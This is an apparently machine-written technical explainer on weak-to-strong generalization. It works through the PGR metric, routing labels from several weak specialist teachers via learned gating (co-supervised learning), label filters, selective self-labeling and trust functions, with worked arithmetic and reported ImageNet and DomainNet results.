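# Supervising a strong model with several weak specialists and learned routing

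## Weak teachers, strong students and the division of labor

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a strong machine-learning model is trained on labels from a weaker model and outperforms it. The strong model is the student and the weaker one is the weak teacher. The student has normally been pre-trained on large amounts of text or images, which gives it broad general ability. Developers adapt it to a particular task by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples paired with correct answers. Weak-to-strong generalization matters when nobody can supply those answers reliably, because the task is too hard or too specialized for the available labelers.

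A strong student trained by a single weak teacher often falls short of its full ability. One possible remedy is to divide the labeling among several specialists, each competent in only one part of the domain. Together they might produce better labels than a generalist with modest competence across the whole domain. But each input then has to be assigned to a specialist, and this step, called routing, can go wrong. Whether the division helps depends on how much better the specialists are than the generalist in their own areas and how often the routing picks the right one.

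### The experiment and its score

The setting comes from an experiment at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were worried about future models whose work people could not check, such as a program of a million complicated lines. No such model existed to test, so they used an analogy, with a small model in the place of the human supervisor and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. The experiment has three steps:

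1. Fine-tune a small pre-trained model on correct labels, measure its accuracy, and have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pre-trained model on those weak labels and measure its accuracy.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, the best that the student could be expected to do.

The third step needs correct labels, which the real problem lacks by definition. It is there only so that the experimenter can keep score. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

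PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If a teacher has an accuracy of 0.50, its student reaches 0.62 and the ceiling is 0.74, the student has gained 0.12 out of a possible 0.24, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its teacher, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), teachers trained on ordinary photographs labeled corrupted ones, and the student did worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

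Burns and colleagues ran the three steps on GPT-4-family models spanning seven orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. Students beat their teachers in almost every pairing. On 22 language classification datasets, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap. On reward modeling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred, students usually recovered about 10%.

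The usual explanation for why a student can outperform the labels it learns from is that it already has the ability from pre-training, and the weak labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. Imitation works against this. Given enough data and training, the student would reproduce the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, and PGR would fall to zero. Both effects appeared in the experiment. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward task often rose at first and then fell before training had gone through the data once.

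As one fix, Burns and colleagues trained the student on a mixture of the teacher's label and the student's own current best guess, with a weight of up to 0.75 on the guess for the largest models. On the language tasks, this raised the median PGR for the smallest teacher and largest student from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students, and no method they tried worked in every setting. They also warned that the pre-training data may have contained similar questions, which would make the student's ability artificially easy to bring out.

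A smaller experiment on images avoids that last problem and lets us check the formula with real numbers. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with an accuracy of 56.6% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The students were classifiers built on DINO, a family of vision models pre-trained without any class labels. The larger DINO model reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. The smaller one reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%. Since PGR is calculated relative to each student's own ceiling, it is safe to use for comparing ways of teaching one student, but not for comparing different students.

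With several teachers, it is no longer obvious whose accuracy should count as the weak teacher's in the PGR formula. Suppose a generalist scores 0.50, the average specialist scores 0.15 on the whole test set because it is useless outside its own part, and the team's routed labels are right 62% of the time. If the student scores 0.68 and the ceiling is 0.74, the same student's PGR is 0.75 measured from the generalist, 0.50 from the routed labels, and about 0.90 from the average specialist. The generalist's score is the sensible baseline for testing whether specialists beat a generalist, because it does not change when the team does.

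Improving a teacher may improve its student by more than the teacher itself improves. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) retrained AlexNet's final layer for varying numbers of steps to get teachers of different strength, and PGR fell steadily as the teacher got weaker. Burns and colleagues also found that PGR rose with teacher size on language tasks and chess puzzles. Student size had a less consistent effect, since larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less on chess. Improving the labels therefore looks more dependable than enlarging the student, and using specialists is one way to improve them.

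### Experts and a gate

Splitting a task among specialists is much older than weak-to-strong training. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed a system of several small networks, called experts, that each handle a subset of the training cases. A single network learning quite different subtasks tends to learn slowly, because adjusting it for one subtask disturbs what it has learned for another. With separate experts, adjusting one does not disturb the others. Another network, the gate, takes the input and gives each expert a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1.

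The experts and the gate are trained together to reduce a single error measure. In its simplest form, the error on a training case is the squared distance between each expert's output and the desired output, weighted by that expert's share and summed over all experts. Training moves each expert's output toward the desired one, most strongly where the expert has a large share. It also raises the share of any expert whose error is below the weighted average and lowers the share of the rest. Small initial differences therefore grow into a division of labor that nobody specified in advance.

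Jacobs and colleagues tested mixtures of experts on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts needed about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target error, while ordinary networks with a similar number of parameters needed 2,200 to 2,400. Every system was 90% accurate on new speakers. Specialization therefore sped up training but didn't improve accuracy, although the data set was probably too easy to show a difference in accuracy. In every run, the gate used only two or three of the experts by the end of training.

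Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, arranged the experts in a tree with a gate at each fork and put the scheme on a probabilistic footing. Their version makes it easy to see where the correct label comes in. For a single gate, let g_i be the share that the gate gives expert i after seeing only the input, and let P_i(y) be the probability that expert i assigned to the correct answer y. Once y is known, Bayes' rule gives a revised share:

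h_i = g_i·P_i(y) / (g_1·P_1(y) + … + g_n·P_n(y))

Training then moves the gate's shares g toward the revised shares h. Suppose two experts have equal shares on a two-class question, and expert A assigns the correct class a probability of 0.8 while expert B assigns it 0.1. A's revised share is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 0.89, so training moves A's share from 0.50 toward 0.89 on similar inputs.

When the correct answer is unavailable, one could average the revised share over all possible answers, weighting each by the probability the mixture gives it. The denominator then cancels, leaving exactly g_i, so the average correction is zero and the gate learns nothing. Alternatively, one could treat the mixture's most probable answer as correct. In the example, the wrong class gets 0.2 from A and 0.9 from B, an average of 0.55, so it wins. B's revised share is then 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82, and the gate shifts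 weight to the expert that was confidently wrong. The classical gate therefore needs some other signal tied to the truth before it can be used with weak teachers. Liu and Alahi use the student's own predictions. Domain labels for the inputs would also work, where they exist, because a gate can learn which inputs are sketches and which are photographs without knowing what any of them depicts.

A second difference is that weak teachers are usually fixed, whereas the experts in a classical mixture are still learning. An expert that keeps receiving unfamiliar cases gradually gets better at them, but a fixed teacher does not, so bad routing stays bad until the routing itself improves. However, the routing only has to work while the training labels are being collected, because the student answers alone afterwards.

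Letting the teachers vote is a poor substitute for the gate. Voting works well when most voters are right more often than not, and specialists violate that condition on almost every input. For example, a question put to five teachers may fall in the field of only one, who answers correctly with probability 0.80, while the other four are always wrong. If two of the four agree on a wrong answer, they outvote the specialist. If all five answers differ, the vote is a tie, and a random choice among them is right only 16% of the time.

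Soft labels give a probability to every class instead of naming just one, as hard labels do. Averaging them can let the specialist's answer prevail if the other teachers spread their probability thinly. Many classifiers cannot do that. For example, a network whose outputs cover only dog breeds must divide all its probability among dogs, even when the picture shows a truck.

### When routed labels beat a generalist's

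How good does the routing have to be? A short calculation gives a first answer. Let r be the routing accuracy, meaning the share of inputs that go to the right specialist. Let a_s be the accuracy of the right specialist, a_o the accuracy of a wrong one, and a_g the accuracy of the generalist. A share r of the labels comes from the right specialist and the remaining 1 − r from a wrong one, so the routed labels are correct at the rate

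r·a_s + (1 − r)·a_o

Specialists give better labels than the generalist if this exceeds a_g. Provided that a_s is larger than a_o, rearranging gives the break-even rule:

r > (a_g − a_o) / (a_s − a_o)

If the right specialist has an accuracy of 0.80, a wrong one 0.10 and the generalist 0.55, the threshold for routing accuracy is 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. The team of specialists therefore does worse than the generalist when more than about 36% of inputs are sent to the wrong specialist. Each additional percentage point of routing accuracy adds 0.7 points of label accuracy. The following variations keep the generalist at 0.55.

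| Team | Right specialist | Wrong specialist | Routing accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| No competence outside the specialty | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Some general competence | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Only slightly better than the generalist | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The second row fits the case where each specialist covers its own set of classes, since a teacher can't output a class that isn't on its list. The threshold is then a_g / a_s. The last row is probably more important. If specialization adds only a few points of accuracy, routing has to be almost perfect for the student to get any of that gain. Adding more and narrower specialists may raise a_s, but it also gives the router more teachers to choose from and more ways to choose the wrong one.

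The rule assumes that routing errors are unrelated to difficulty, but in practice they will often be related. At a routing accuracy of 0.80, the formula gives labels that are 66% correct. Suppose wrong specialists are still right 10% of the time. If the right specialist would have gotten every misrouted input wrong anyway, 82% of the labels are correct. If it would have gotten every one right, 62% are. The first case seems more likely, since a blurred or unusual picture is hard both to route and to classify. If so, the rule is somewhat too strict on specialists.

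A more serious limitation is that the rule concerns labels, whereas the goal is a good student. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate but different kinds of error, for instance by flipping the labels of random examples or of the longest ones, and the students trained on them varied widely. In a controlled test on science questions, random errors did little harm because the student could not predict them and averaged them out. Errors that the student could easily reproduce left it hardly better than its teacher. In an extreme version, the researchers wrote the teacher's label into every question, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

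The same should hold for routing, though this is an inference from those tests, which did not measure it. Scattered misroutings act like noise, but a router that sends every picture of a wolf to the dog specialist produces a consistent mistake, which the student can learn. Two teams with equal label accuracy may therefore produce quite different students, and a team just above the break-even point may still do worse than the generalist.

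### Three comparisons

Label accuracy does not settle the matter, so the students themselves have to be compared. Comparing a student taught by routed specialists with one taught by a single generalist shows whether the arrangement is worth having, but not why. Any benefit could come from specialization or simply from having more teachers, since combining several models tends to cancel some of their individual errors even when they all cover the same ground.

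A team of specialists therefore needs to be compared with an equal number of generalists. Jeon and colleagues use teachers of roughly this kind, mostly copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Only the specialists' gain over such a group can be attributed to specialization. The two groups still differ in training computation. Eight specialists that each train on an eighth of the data together need about as much computation as one generalist, while eight generalists trained on all the data need eight times as much. A careful study would report the training budget next to the result.

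Oracle routing sends each input to the right specialist by using information that no real scheme has. The gap between learned and oracle routing shows how much the learned routing loses. Suppose the student reaches 0.60 with one generalist, 0.63 with eight generalists, 0.67 with eight specialists and learned routing, and 0.71 with the same specialists and oracle routing. Replacing one generalist with eight specialists and learned routing gains 0.07. Having eight teachers instead of one accounts for 0.03 of that, and specialization accounts for the other 0.04, half of the 0.08 it could have added with perfect routing. Without the eight-generalist comparison, the whole 0.07 would appear to come from specialization.

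An oracle router can be defined as one that is given the correct domain, or as one that is given the correct answer and picks any teacher who gives it. If one specialist is right 80% of the time and seven others are each right 10% of the time by luck, a domain oracle produces labels that are 80% correct. An answer oracle reaches about 90% if the teachers' errors are independent, because it also uses the lucky guesses. The same learned router will therefore look worse when compared with the answer oracle than with the domain oracle.

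## How co-supervised learning lets the student choose its teachers

A classical gate needs correct answers to learn from. Liu and Alahi put the student's latest predictions in their place. A strong student can often tell roughly what an input is before it can name the exact class, and a rough idea may be enough to find the specialist who can. They call the method co-supervised learning, and it runs as follows:

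1. A generalist labels the training inputs and the student learns from those labels. This is ordinary weak-to-strong training.
2. A group of specialists labels the same inputs.
3. For each input, the method finds the specialist whose output best matches the current student's prediction and takes that specialist's label.
4. It drops the labels that look doubtful.
5. The student trains on the rest.

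Steps 2 to 5 then repeat with a larger group of narrower specialists. On ImageNet, the groups had two, four and eight specialists, with the 1,000 classes divided evenly within each group. On DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs, two specialists covered three styles each and then six covered one each. Narrower specialists contain more knowledge collectively, but matching an input to the right one is harder. Starting with broad specialists keeps the choice easy while the student's predictions are still poor.

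### Supervision in levels

Liu and Alahi describe the teachers as a tree. Suppose a generalist branches into two specialists, and these branch into three narrower ones. Let z₁ be the part of the domain that input x belongs to at the first level, and z₂ the part at the second. The probability that the teachers together give to label y is then

p(y | x) = Σ over z₁ of p(z₁ | x) · [ Σ over z₂ of p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(y | x, z₂) ]

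Each specialist's answer counts in proportion to the probability that the input is in its area, which is the product of the probabilities along its branch. Suppose a picture is a drawing with probability 0.8 and a photograph with probability 0.2. If it is a drawing, it is a sketch with probability 0.75 and a painting with probability 0.25. The sketch specialist gives "wolf" a probability of 0.5, the painting specialist 0.2 and the photo specialist 0.1. The team's probability for "wolf" is then 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.36.

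The method never computes this sum because it takes each label from a single specialist. At each level, it chooses among all the specialists, regardless of which branch it chose at the level above. This helps because an input that goes to the wrong specialist in one round can still reach the right one in the next.

### Choosing one specialist

Let ŷ be the class that the current student predicts for x. The probability that specialist z is the right one, given that prediction, is

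p(z | x, ŷ) = p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z) / Σ over all z′ of p(z′ | x) · p(ŷ | x, z′)

This is the revised share from the classical mixture of experts with the student's guess in place of the correct answer. The first factor, p(z | x), is the prior, meaning how likely each specialist is before anyone looks at the student's guess. It can come from a classifier that recognizes domains, or it can be the same for every specialist. The second factor is the probability that the specialist gives to the student's guess. If the specialists' areas do not overlap, Liu and Alahi simply take the specialist with the largest product:

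ẑ = the z that maximizes p(z | x) · p(ŷ | x, z)

Suppose the student guesses "dog" for a picture and the two specialists have equal priors. The photo specialist gives "dog" a probability of 0.2, while the sketch specialist gives "dog" 0.4 and "wolf" 0.5. Multiplying each prior by the probability of "dog" gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the photo specialist and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the sketch specialist, so their posteriors are 1/3 and 2/3. The method chooses the sketch specialist and takes its top label, "wolf", even though the choice was based on the student's guess of "dog". With soft labels, the student would train on the specialist's whole distribution, including the 0.4 for "dog".

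This lets the method teach the student something new. If the guess itself became the label, the student would only be training on its own answers. A good prior can also change which specialist is chosen. If a domain classifier gave the photo specialist a prior probability above 2/3, that specialist would be chosen even though it assigns a lower probability to "dog".

With equal priors, however, the more strongly a specialist rejects the student's label, the more likely the rule is to give the input to a less competent one. Suppose the picture is a sketch of a wolf and the sketch specialist is better than before, so that it gives "wolf" 0.85 and "dog" only 0.10. Its product falls to 0.05 while the photo specialist's stays at 0.10, so the photo specialist now gets the picture. A specialist can therefore correct the student only if it also gives the student's wrong label a fairly high probability.

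In the extreme case of hard labels, each specialist reports one class and no probabilities, so p(ŷ | x, z) is 1 for a specialist who agrees with the student's guess and 0 for everyone else. The new label then repeats the guess if any specialist agrees with it, and the formula divides zero by zero if none does. Specialists who share the same classes therefore have to supply probabilities for the routing, even if the student trains on hard labels afterwards. Many human experts would find it difficult to supply them.

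The rule also compares probabilities across teachers, which assumes that a probability of 0.4 means the same thing from each. It can assign unfamiliar pictures to a network that is overconfident on them, provided the network's answer happens to match the student's. More generally, a teacher close to the student is not necessarily useful to it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes the related point that a weak teacher's value depends on which student is learning from it, as well as on the teacher's own errors.

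### The likeness to expectation-maximization

Liu and Alahi compare their procedure to expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when part of the data is hidden. Jordan and Jacobs used the same algorithm for their tree of experts. The expectation step uses the current model to estimate the hidden part, and the maximization step refits the model as if that estimate were right. The two steps alternate until the results barely change.

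In co-supervised learning, both the correct label and the right specialist are unknown, and knowing either would make the other much easier to estimate. Choosing specialists corresponds to the expectation step, and retraining the student corresponds to the maximization step. As the student improves, it should choose better specialists, whose labels should then improve it further.

The procedure only loosely resembles expectation-maximization, though. A round of proper expectation-maximization never lowers the probability that the model gives to the observed data, but this guarantee requires the data to stay the same from round to round. Here the student's guesses stand in for the labels, the team of teachers changes at each level, and the filter removes some examples. The procedure also makes only one pass per level instead of repeating until the assignments settle. A round therefore isn't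 guaranteed to help, and if the first student is poor enough, it may choose bad specialists and learn from their mistakes.

### When each specialist has its own classes

The rule becomes much simpler when the specialists divide the classes among themselves, as they did on ImageNet. Suppose m specialists have separate sets of classes, C₁ to C_m, that together cover every class. Each specialist gives zero probability to any class outside its set. The student's guess ŷ lies in exactly one set, say C_j. Every specialist other than j gives ŷ a probability of zero, so its product is zero whatever its prior. Specialist j therefore has a posterior of 1, as long as it gives ŷ a nonzero probability.

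The input therefore always goes to the specialist whose set of classes contains the student's guess, and the new label has to come from that same set. If the true class is in another set, the new label will be wrong, however good the specialists are.

The code that Liu and Alahi released, *Co-Supervised Learning in Visual Recognition*, takes the student's top guess, looks up which range of classes contains it, and uses the label from the specialist for that range. Each specialist trains only on images of its own classes but keeps all 1,000 outputs, so its probability for other classes would be small instead of exactly zero. This doesn't affect the routing, because the lookup doesn't use the specialists' probabilities. According to its documentation, the code is a simplified version of the method, so the experiments in the paper may have differed in detail, but the derivation gives nearly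 the same rule.

Some classes that the student is likely to confuse are in different specialists' sets. The code splits the classes by their position in the standard ImageNet list, which groups animals by kind but puts most objects in roughly alphabetical order. "Acoustic guitar" is in the first 500 classes and "electric guitar" is in the second 500, so a student that mistakes one for the other gets a wrong label at every level. The boundary at class 250 falls between two sled dogs, the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky. If there are two specialists, both breeds are in the same set and the specialist can correct the mistake, but if there are four or eight, the breeds are in different sets and the specialist can't correct it.

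Narrower specialists leave less room for correction in general. Let s be the student's accuracy and q the share of its wrong guesses that fall in the right set. The routing accuracy is then

r = s + (1 − s)·q

As a rough example, suppose the student is right 60% of the time, its errors are spread evenly over the other 999 classes, and the generalist's accuracy is 0.50. The wrong specialist for an input never labels it correctly here, so the specialists produce better labels than the generalist only if their accuracy on their own inputs exceeds 0.50 / r.

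| Specialists | Classes each | Wrong guesses in the right set | Routing accuracy | Specialist accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 250 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 125 | 12% | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Assuming evenly spread errors is pessimistic, because models mostly confuse similar things and many similar animals are in the same set. Routing accuracy should still approach the student's own accuracy as the sets get smaller, and with one class per specialist the label would be the student's guess. A split that keeps easily confused classes together would give the specialists more to correct.

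A student can still escape a wrong set through retraining. Suppose the student recognizes 70% of husky pictures and mistakes the other 30% for malamutes. Most huskies then reach the right specialist and, if that specialist is good, get the right label. The retrained student sees mostly correct labels on pictures that look like huskies, so it may classify the remaining 30% correctly in the next round. If the shares were reversed, most huskies would get a malamute specialist's labels and retraining would entrench the mistake. The released code helps a little because it fits a new final layer to the pre-trained model at each level, so old mistakes reach the new student only through the labels it gets and the examples the filter keeps.

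None of this applies when the specialists are divided by style. A sketch specialist and a photo specialist can both label a picture "wolf", so the student's guess doesn't determine which specialist is chosen, and the specialists' labels can override it. But a guess of "dog" doesn't directly indicate whether the picture is a sketch. With equal priors, the choice depends entirely on how much probability each specialist happens to give to "dog", so a domain classifier seems much more valuable in this case.

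### Two filters for doubtful labels

Even perfect routing leaves some wrong labels, because some inputs are too hard for every specialist. A common way to remove wrong labels is to drop those that differ most from the student's predictions. This assumes that labels far from the prediction are also far from the truth, which is reasonable only where the student is usually right. The number of labels to drop can be set from the noise rate if it is known, or from an estimate based on a small set of examples relabeled by experts. Liu and Alahi rule out expert relabeling for superhuman students, since no such expert would exist. They also report that existing methods of estimating the noise rate were far off in weak-to-strong training, which they attribute to the assumption that models or examples err independently.

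Instead, they require agreement between models. At each level k, they train an additional local student for each specialist m. It learns from that specialist's labels alone, and so becomes a strong model's version of one specialist. A label has to pass two tests:

- **Teacher-student consistency:** d(ŷ_km, ỹ_km) < ε. The specialist's label ỹ_km must be close to the local student's prediction ŷ_km.
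- **Local-global consistency:** d(ŷ_k, ŷ_km) < ε. The local student's prediction must be close to the prediction ŷ_k of the general student, which covers the whole domain.

Here d is a distance measure and ε is a fixed threshold. In the experiments, "close" meant that the class was among the three that the other model ranked highest (top-3 agreement). Each pass removes only the more suspicious labels, and repeating this over the levels is supposed to clean the labels thoroughly.

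The teacher-student test catches isolated mistakes. Suppose the dog specialist labels one picture of a retriever as a poodle. The local student has learned from many correctly labeled retrievers, so its top three predictions will probably be retrievers and similar breeds, and the test will discard the poodle label. How well this works depends on how long the local student trains, because it learns from the same labels that it then checks. In the ImageNet experiment, the students had only about 40 training images per class. With enough training, a local student would reproduce the specialist's mistakes, and the test would accept every label.

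The local-global test catches some routing mistakes. Suppose the general student is unsure about a picture of a truck, and its top three answers are "bulldog", "truck" and "sofa". The picture goes to the dog specialist. The local student for dogs, which has learned only about dogs, answers "poodle". That isn't in the general student's top three, so the test discards the label. If the general student had confidently ranked three dog breeds highest, one of them might well have matched the local student's answer, and the label would have passed.

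Errors that all the models share pass both tests. If a specialist labels every picture of one breed as another, the local student learns the same mistake, and the general student may already have learned it from the generalist. The design of the image experiments makes shared errors likely. The generalist and all the specialists use the same AlexNet features and differ only in the final layer, while all the students use the same DINOv2 features. The three models that have to agree therefore rely on only two sets of features. These errors also matter most, because Burns and colleagues found that mistakes the student can easily reproduce do much more harm than random ones.

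Label accuracy can overstate how much filtering helps the student. Suppose 66% of the routed labels are correct, and the filters keep 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 59.4 / 73.0, or about 81%, of the remaining labels are correct. But the wrong labels that remain are the ones the student already rates as plausible, so the student may improve less than the 15-point gain in label accuracy suggests.

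The filters also discard good labels. They are likely to drop a specialist's correct label when the class isn't in the general student's top three, which is when the student has the most to learn. The wolf in the earlier example would stay only if the students also considered "wolf" a likely answer. The threshold is a compromise between dropping good labels and keeping bad ones. If the general student accepted only its own top class, the labels that passed would mostly repeat what it already predicted. Top-3 agreement is a demanding test with 1,000 classes, but every label would pass in a two-class task, such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

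The released code uses a simpler filter with no local students. It measures how often the chosen specialist's label is among the general student's top three. If that happens for 70% of the examples, the code keeps the 70% whose labels the student gives the highest probability, which are not necessarily the same examples. For instance, one label might be the student's third choice with a probability of 0.01, because the student is nearly certain of something else, while another is its fourth choice with a probability of 0.16, because the student is unsure. A top-3 test would keep only the first label, but the code ranks the second higher. That seems better, since a label that the student considers almost impossible is more suspicious than one that narrowly misses the top three. The code also lengthens training to make up for the dropped examples, so filtered and unfiltered runs take about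 the same number of training steps.

### Letting the student label what it already knows

Co-supervised learning always takes its labels from a teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) instead routes between a single weak teacher and the student, using the student's own answer whenever the student can probably answer correctly.

The decision comes from a classifier called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. To train it, the researchers had the student answer questions from ARC, a set of science questions with known answers, and recorded which ones it got right. They then trained the student to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. On a new task, the student's own answer becomes the training label if the score is above 0.8, and the weak teacher supplies the label if the score is below that. The student trains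 on this mixture of labels while continuing to train on the P(IK) task.

The weak labels also go through a smoothing step, which moves each one toward the labels of similar questions in the same batch:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the batch's labels

The weights depend on how similar the student's internal representations of the questions are. Labels run from 0 to 1, so smoothing can raise a label by at most 0.1. It can reverse only weak labels between about 0.44 and 0.56.

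The student was Qwen-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. In each task, it judged whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. SciQ has science questions, while BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension. The table gives the PGR in percent. "Best alternative" is the highest score among five other ways of training on the weak labels, including the method of Burns and colleagues that mixes in the student's own guesses.

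| Weak teacher | Task | Plain fine-tuning | Best alternative | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 36.1 | 44.6 |

The selective method scored highest in every comparison, though on BoolQ with the stronger teacher its lead was negligible. It is less clear how much of the lead is due to selection, because the method gets correct labels for ARC and plain fine-tuning does not. Lang and colleagues also tested a version that trained the P(IK) classifier on ARC but ignored it and used the weak teacher's labels throughout. With the Qwen-1.8B teacher, this alone raised PGR from 44.8 to 64.4 on SciQ, from 17.6 to 33.1 on BoolQ and from 21.2 to 29.7 on CosmosQA. Using the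 classifier to select labels, without smoothing, raised PGR further to 67.0, 38.1 and 37.7. Selection therefore added about 3, 5 and 8 points, and on SciQ and BoolQ the additional training on correctly labeled science questions accounted for most of the gain.

The classifier also has to work on tasks it was not trained for. We can measure this by how often it scores a question the student can answer above one it can't, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training on ARC, the classifier was right 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It reached only 64% on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, which is no better than guessing. A classifier trained on GSM8K reached 69%, so part of the failure on math came from poor transfer from ARC. This is worrying for the intended use, because tasks that nobody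 can label are likely to be harder than the training tasks and different from them.

When the student is confidently wrong, the selective method uses its answer as a training label. Co-supervised learning instead uses that answer to choose a specialist, which may still label the input correctly if it covers the true class. But when the student is right and the chosen specialist is wrong, co-supervised learning can't keep the student's answer and can at best drop the example. The two methods could be combined by treating the student as another possible source of the label for each input, but that would need a reliable estimate of when the student is right.

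### Looking inside the teacher

A teacher's internal activations may also indicate whether a label is trustworthy. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a language model's activations whether the model's answer was correct. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers and applied it to five other sets. The student then learned only from the weak labels with the highest predicted trust.

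They compared this with a filter that keeps a label only if two independent weak teachers agree on it. All the methods used the same number of examples. Each method's score is its improvement over the student's accuracy before training, divided by the improvement from training on correct labels. PGR instead measures improvement over the teacher's accuracy.

| Student | Random weak labels | Two teachers agree | Trust function |
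|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 48% | 67% | 99% |
| OLMo2-13B | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 75% | 101% |

Selecting data by agreement helped the OLMo2 students but did worse than random selection for the two Qwen3 students. The agreement was between two teachers rather than between a teacher and a student, so this is only indirect evidence about Liu and Alahi's filters. It does show that filtering by agreement can be worse than not filtering.

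One reason might be that agreement favors easy examples, as trust functions do. On chess puzzles, which come with difficulty ratings, the trust function selected easier puzzles than random sampling did. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then drew puzzles as difficult as the ones it selected, but without using the trust scores. With these puzzles, the accuracy of a student with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function. The accuracy of a student with 14 billion parameters fell from 38.1% to 35.9%, but rose to 44.1% with the trust function. Selecting easier puzzles thus explains much of the benefit for the small student but not for the large one.

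Trust functions could in principle replace the student's guess as the router, by sending each input to the specialist with the highest predicted chance of being right. A confident specialist would then not lose an input because the student is wrong. But each specialist would need its own trust function and some correctly labeled questions to train it on, and the scores would have to be comparable across specialists. The trust functions would also need access to the specialists' activations, which rules out human teachers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested trust functions with one teacher at a time and left several teachers to future work. They also found that the predictions got worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

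## Co-supervised learning tested on ImageNet and DomainNet

Liu and Alahi tested co-supervised learning with specialists for separate classes on ImageNet and for separate visual styles on DomainNet.

The experiments trained only linear classifiers, called heads, on top of fixed features. The teachers used features from AlexNet, and the student used features from DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a much stronger model. This setup required little computation, but it made the specialists only partly specialized, because even a teacher assigned 125 ImageNet classes used AlexNet features trained on all 1,000.

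In the preliminary test with AlexNet heads, PGR had fallen steadily as the teacher got less training, so a single generalist teacher most needs help when it is poorly trained. Liu and Alahi therefore kept the teachers weak by training their heads for only one epoch, or one pass through the training data.

They ran each experiment with three random seeds, using both hard and soft labels. Soft labels spread some probability over other classes, which can help a student by discouraging overconfidence. This benefit has little to do with the teacher's knowledge, and a gain that also appears with hard labels can't come from it alone.

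### Two, four and eight specialists on ImageNet

The teachers learned from ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images. They then labeled images from the separate 50,000-image validation set, which was split into 40,000 images for training the student and 10,000 for testing it.

Liu and Alahi first measured label accuracy. With oracle routing, each doubling of the number of specialists raised accuracy by more than 0.05, so eight specialists were at least 0.15 more accurate than the generalist. Learned routing achieved about two-thirds of this gain, or roughly 0.10.

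That is a good result for the routing. If the generalist's accuracy was 0.50, then eight specialists reached 0.65 with the oracle and 0.60 with learned routing, so learned routing kept about 92% (0.60 / 0.65) of the oracle's correct labels. The earlier rough estimate was that only 65% of images would go to the right one of eight specialists, but its assumptions about the student were probably too pessimistic. The right specialist may also have mislabeled many of the misrouted images anyway.

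Students trained on the better labels also performed better. With eight specialists and filtered labels, PGR was more than 15% higher than with the single teacher, for both hard and soft labels. The released code plots PGR as a percentage, so the 15% difference is almost certainly in percentage points. A 15-point gain would raise a PGR of 40% to 55%, while a 15% relative gain would raise it only to 46%. The code also uses the generalist's accuracy as the baseline for every student.

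The gain in accuracy is fairly modest. The code sets the ceiling at 0.74, though it uses a smaller DINOv2 model by default, so the ceiling for ViT-B/14 may be somewhat higher. If the generalist's accuracy is 0.50, the gap is 0.24 and 15 points of PGR equal 0.036 in accuracy. If the generalist's accuracy is 0.40, they equal 0.051. The student's accuracy therefore rose perhaps a third to a half as much as the labels' accuracy did. One likely reason is that the student already corrects many of the generalist's mistakes on its own. Another is that learned routing uses the student's prediction to choose the set of classes, so part of the improvement in the labels comes from information the student already had.

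The 15 points combine the gains from adding specialists and from filtering. Liu and Alahi report that adding specialists raised PGR and that filtering raised it further in every setting they tried, so 15 points is an upper estimate of the gain from specialists alone.

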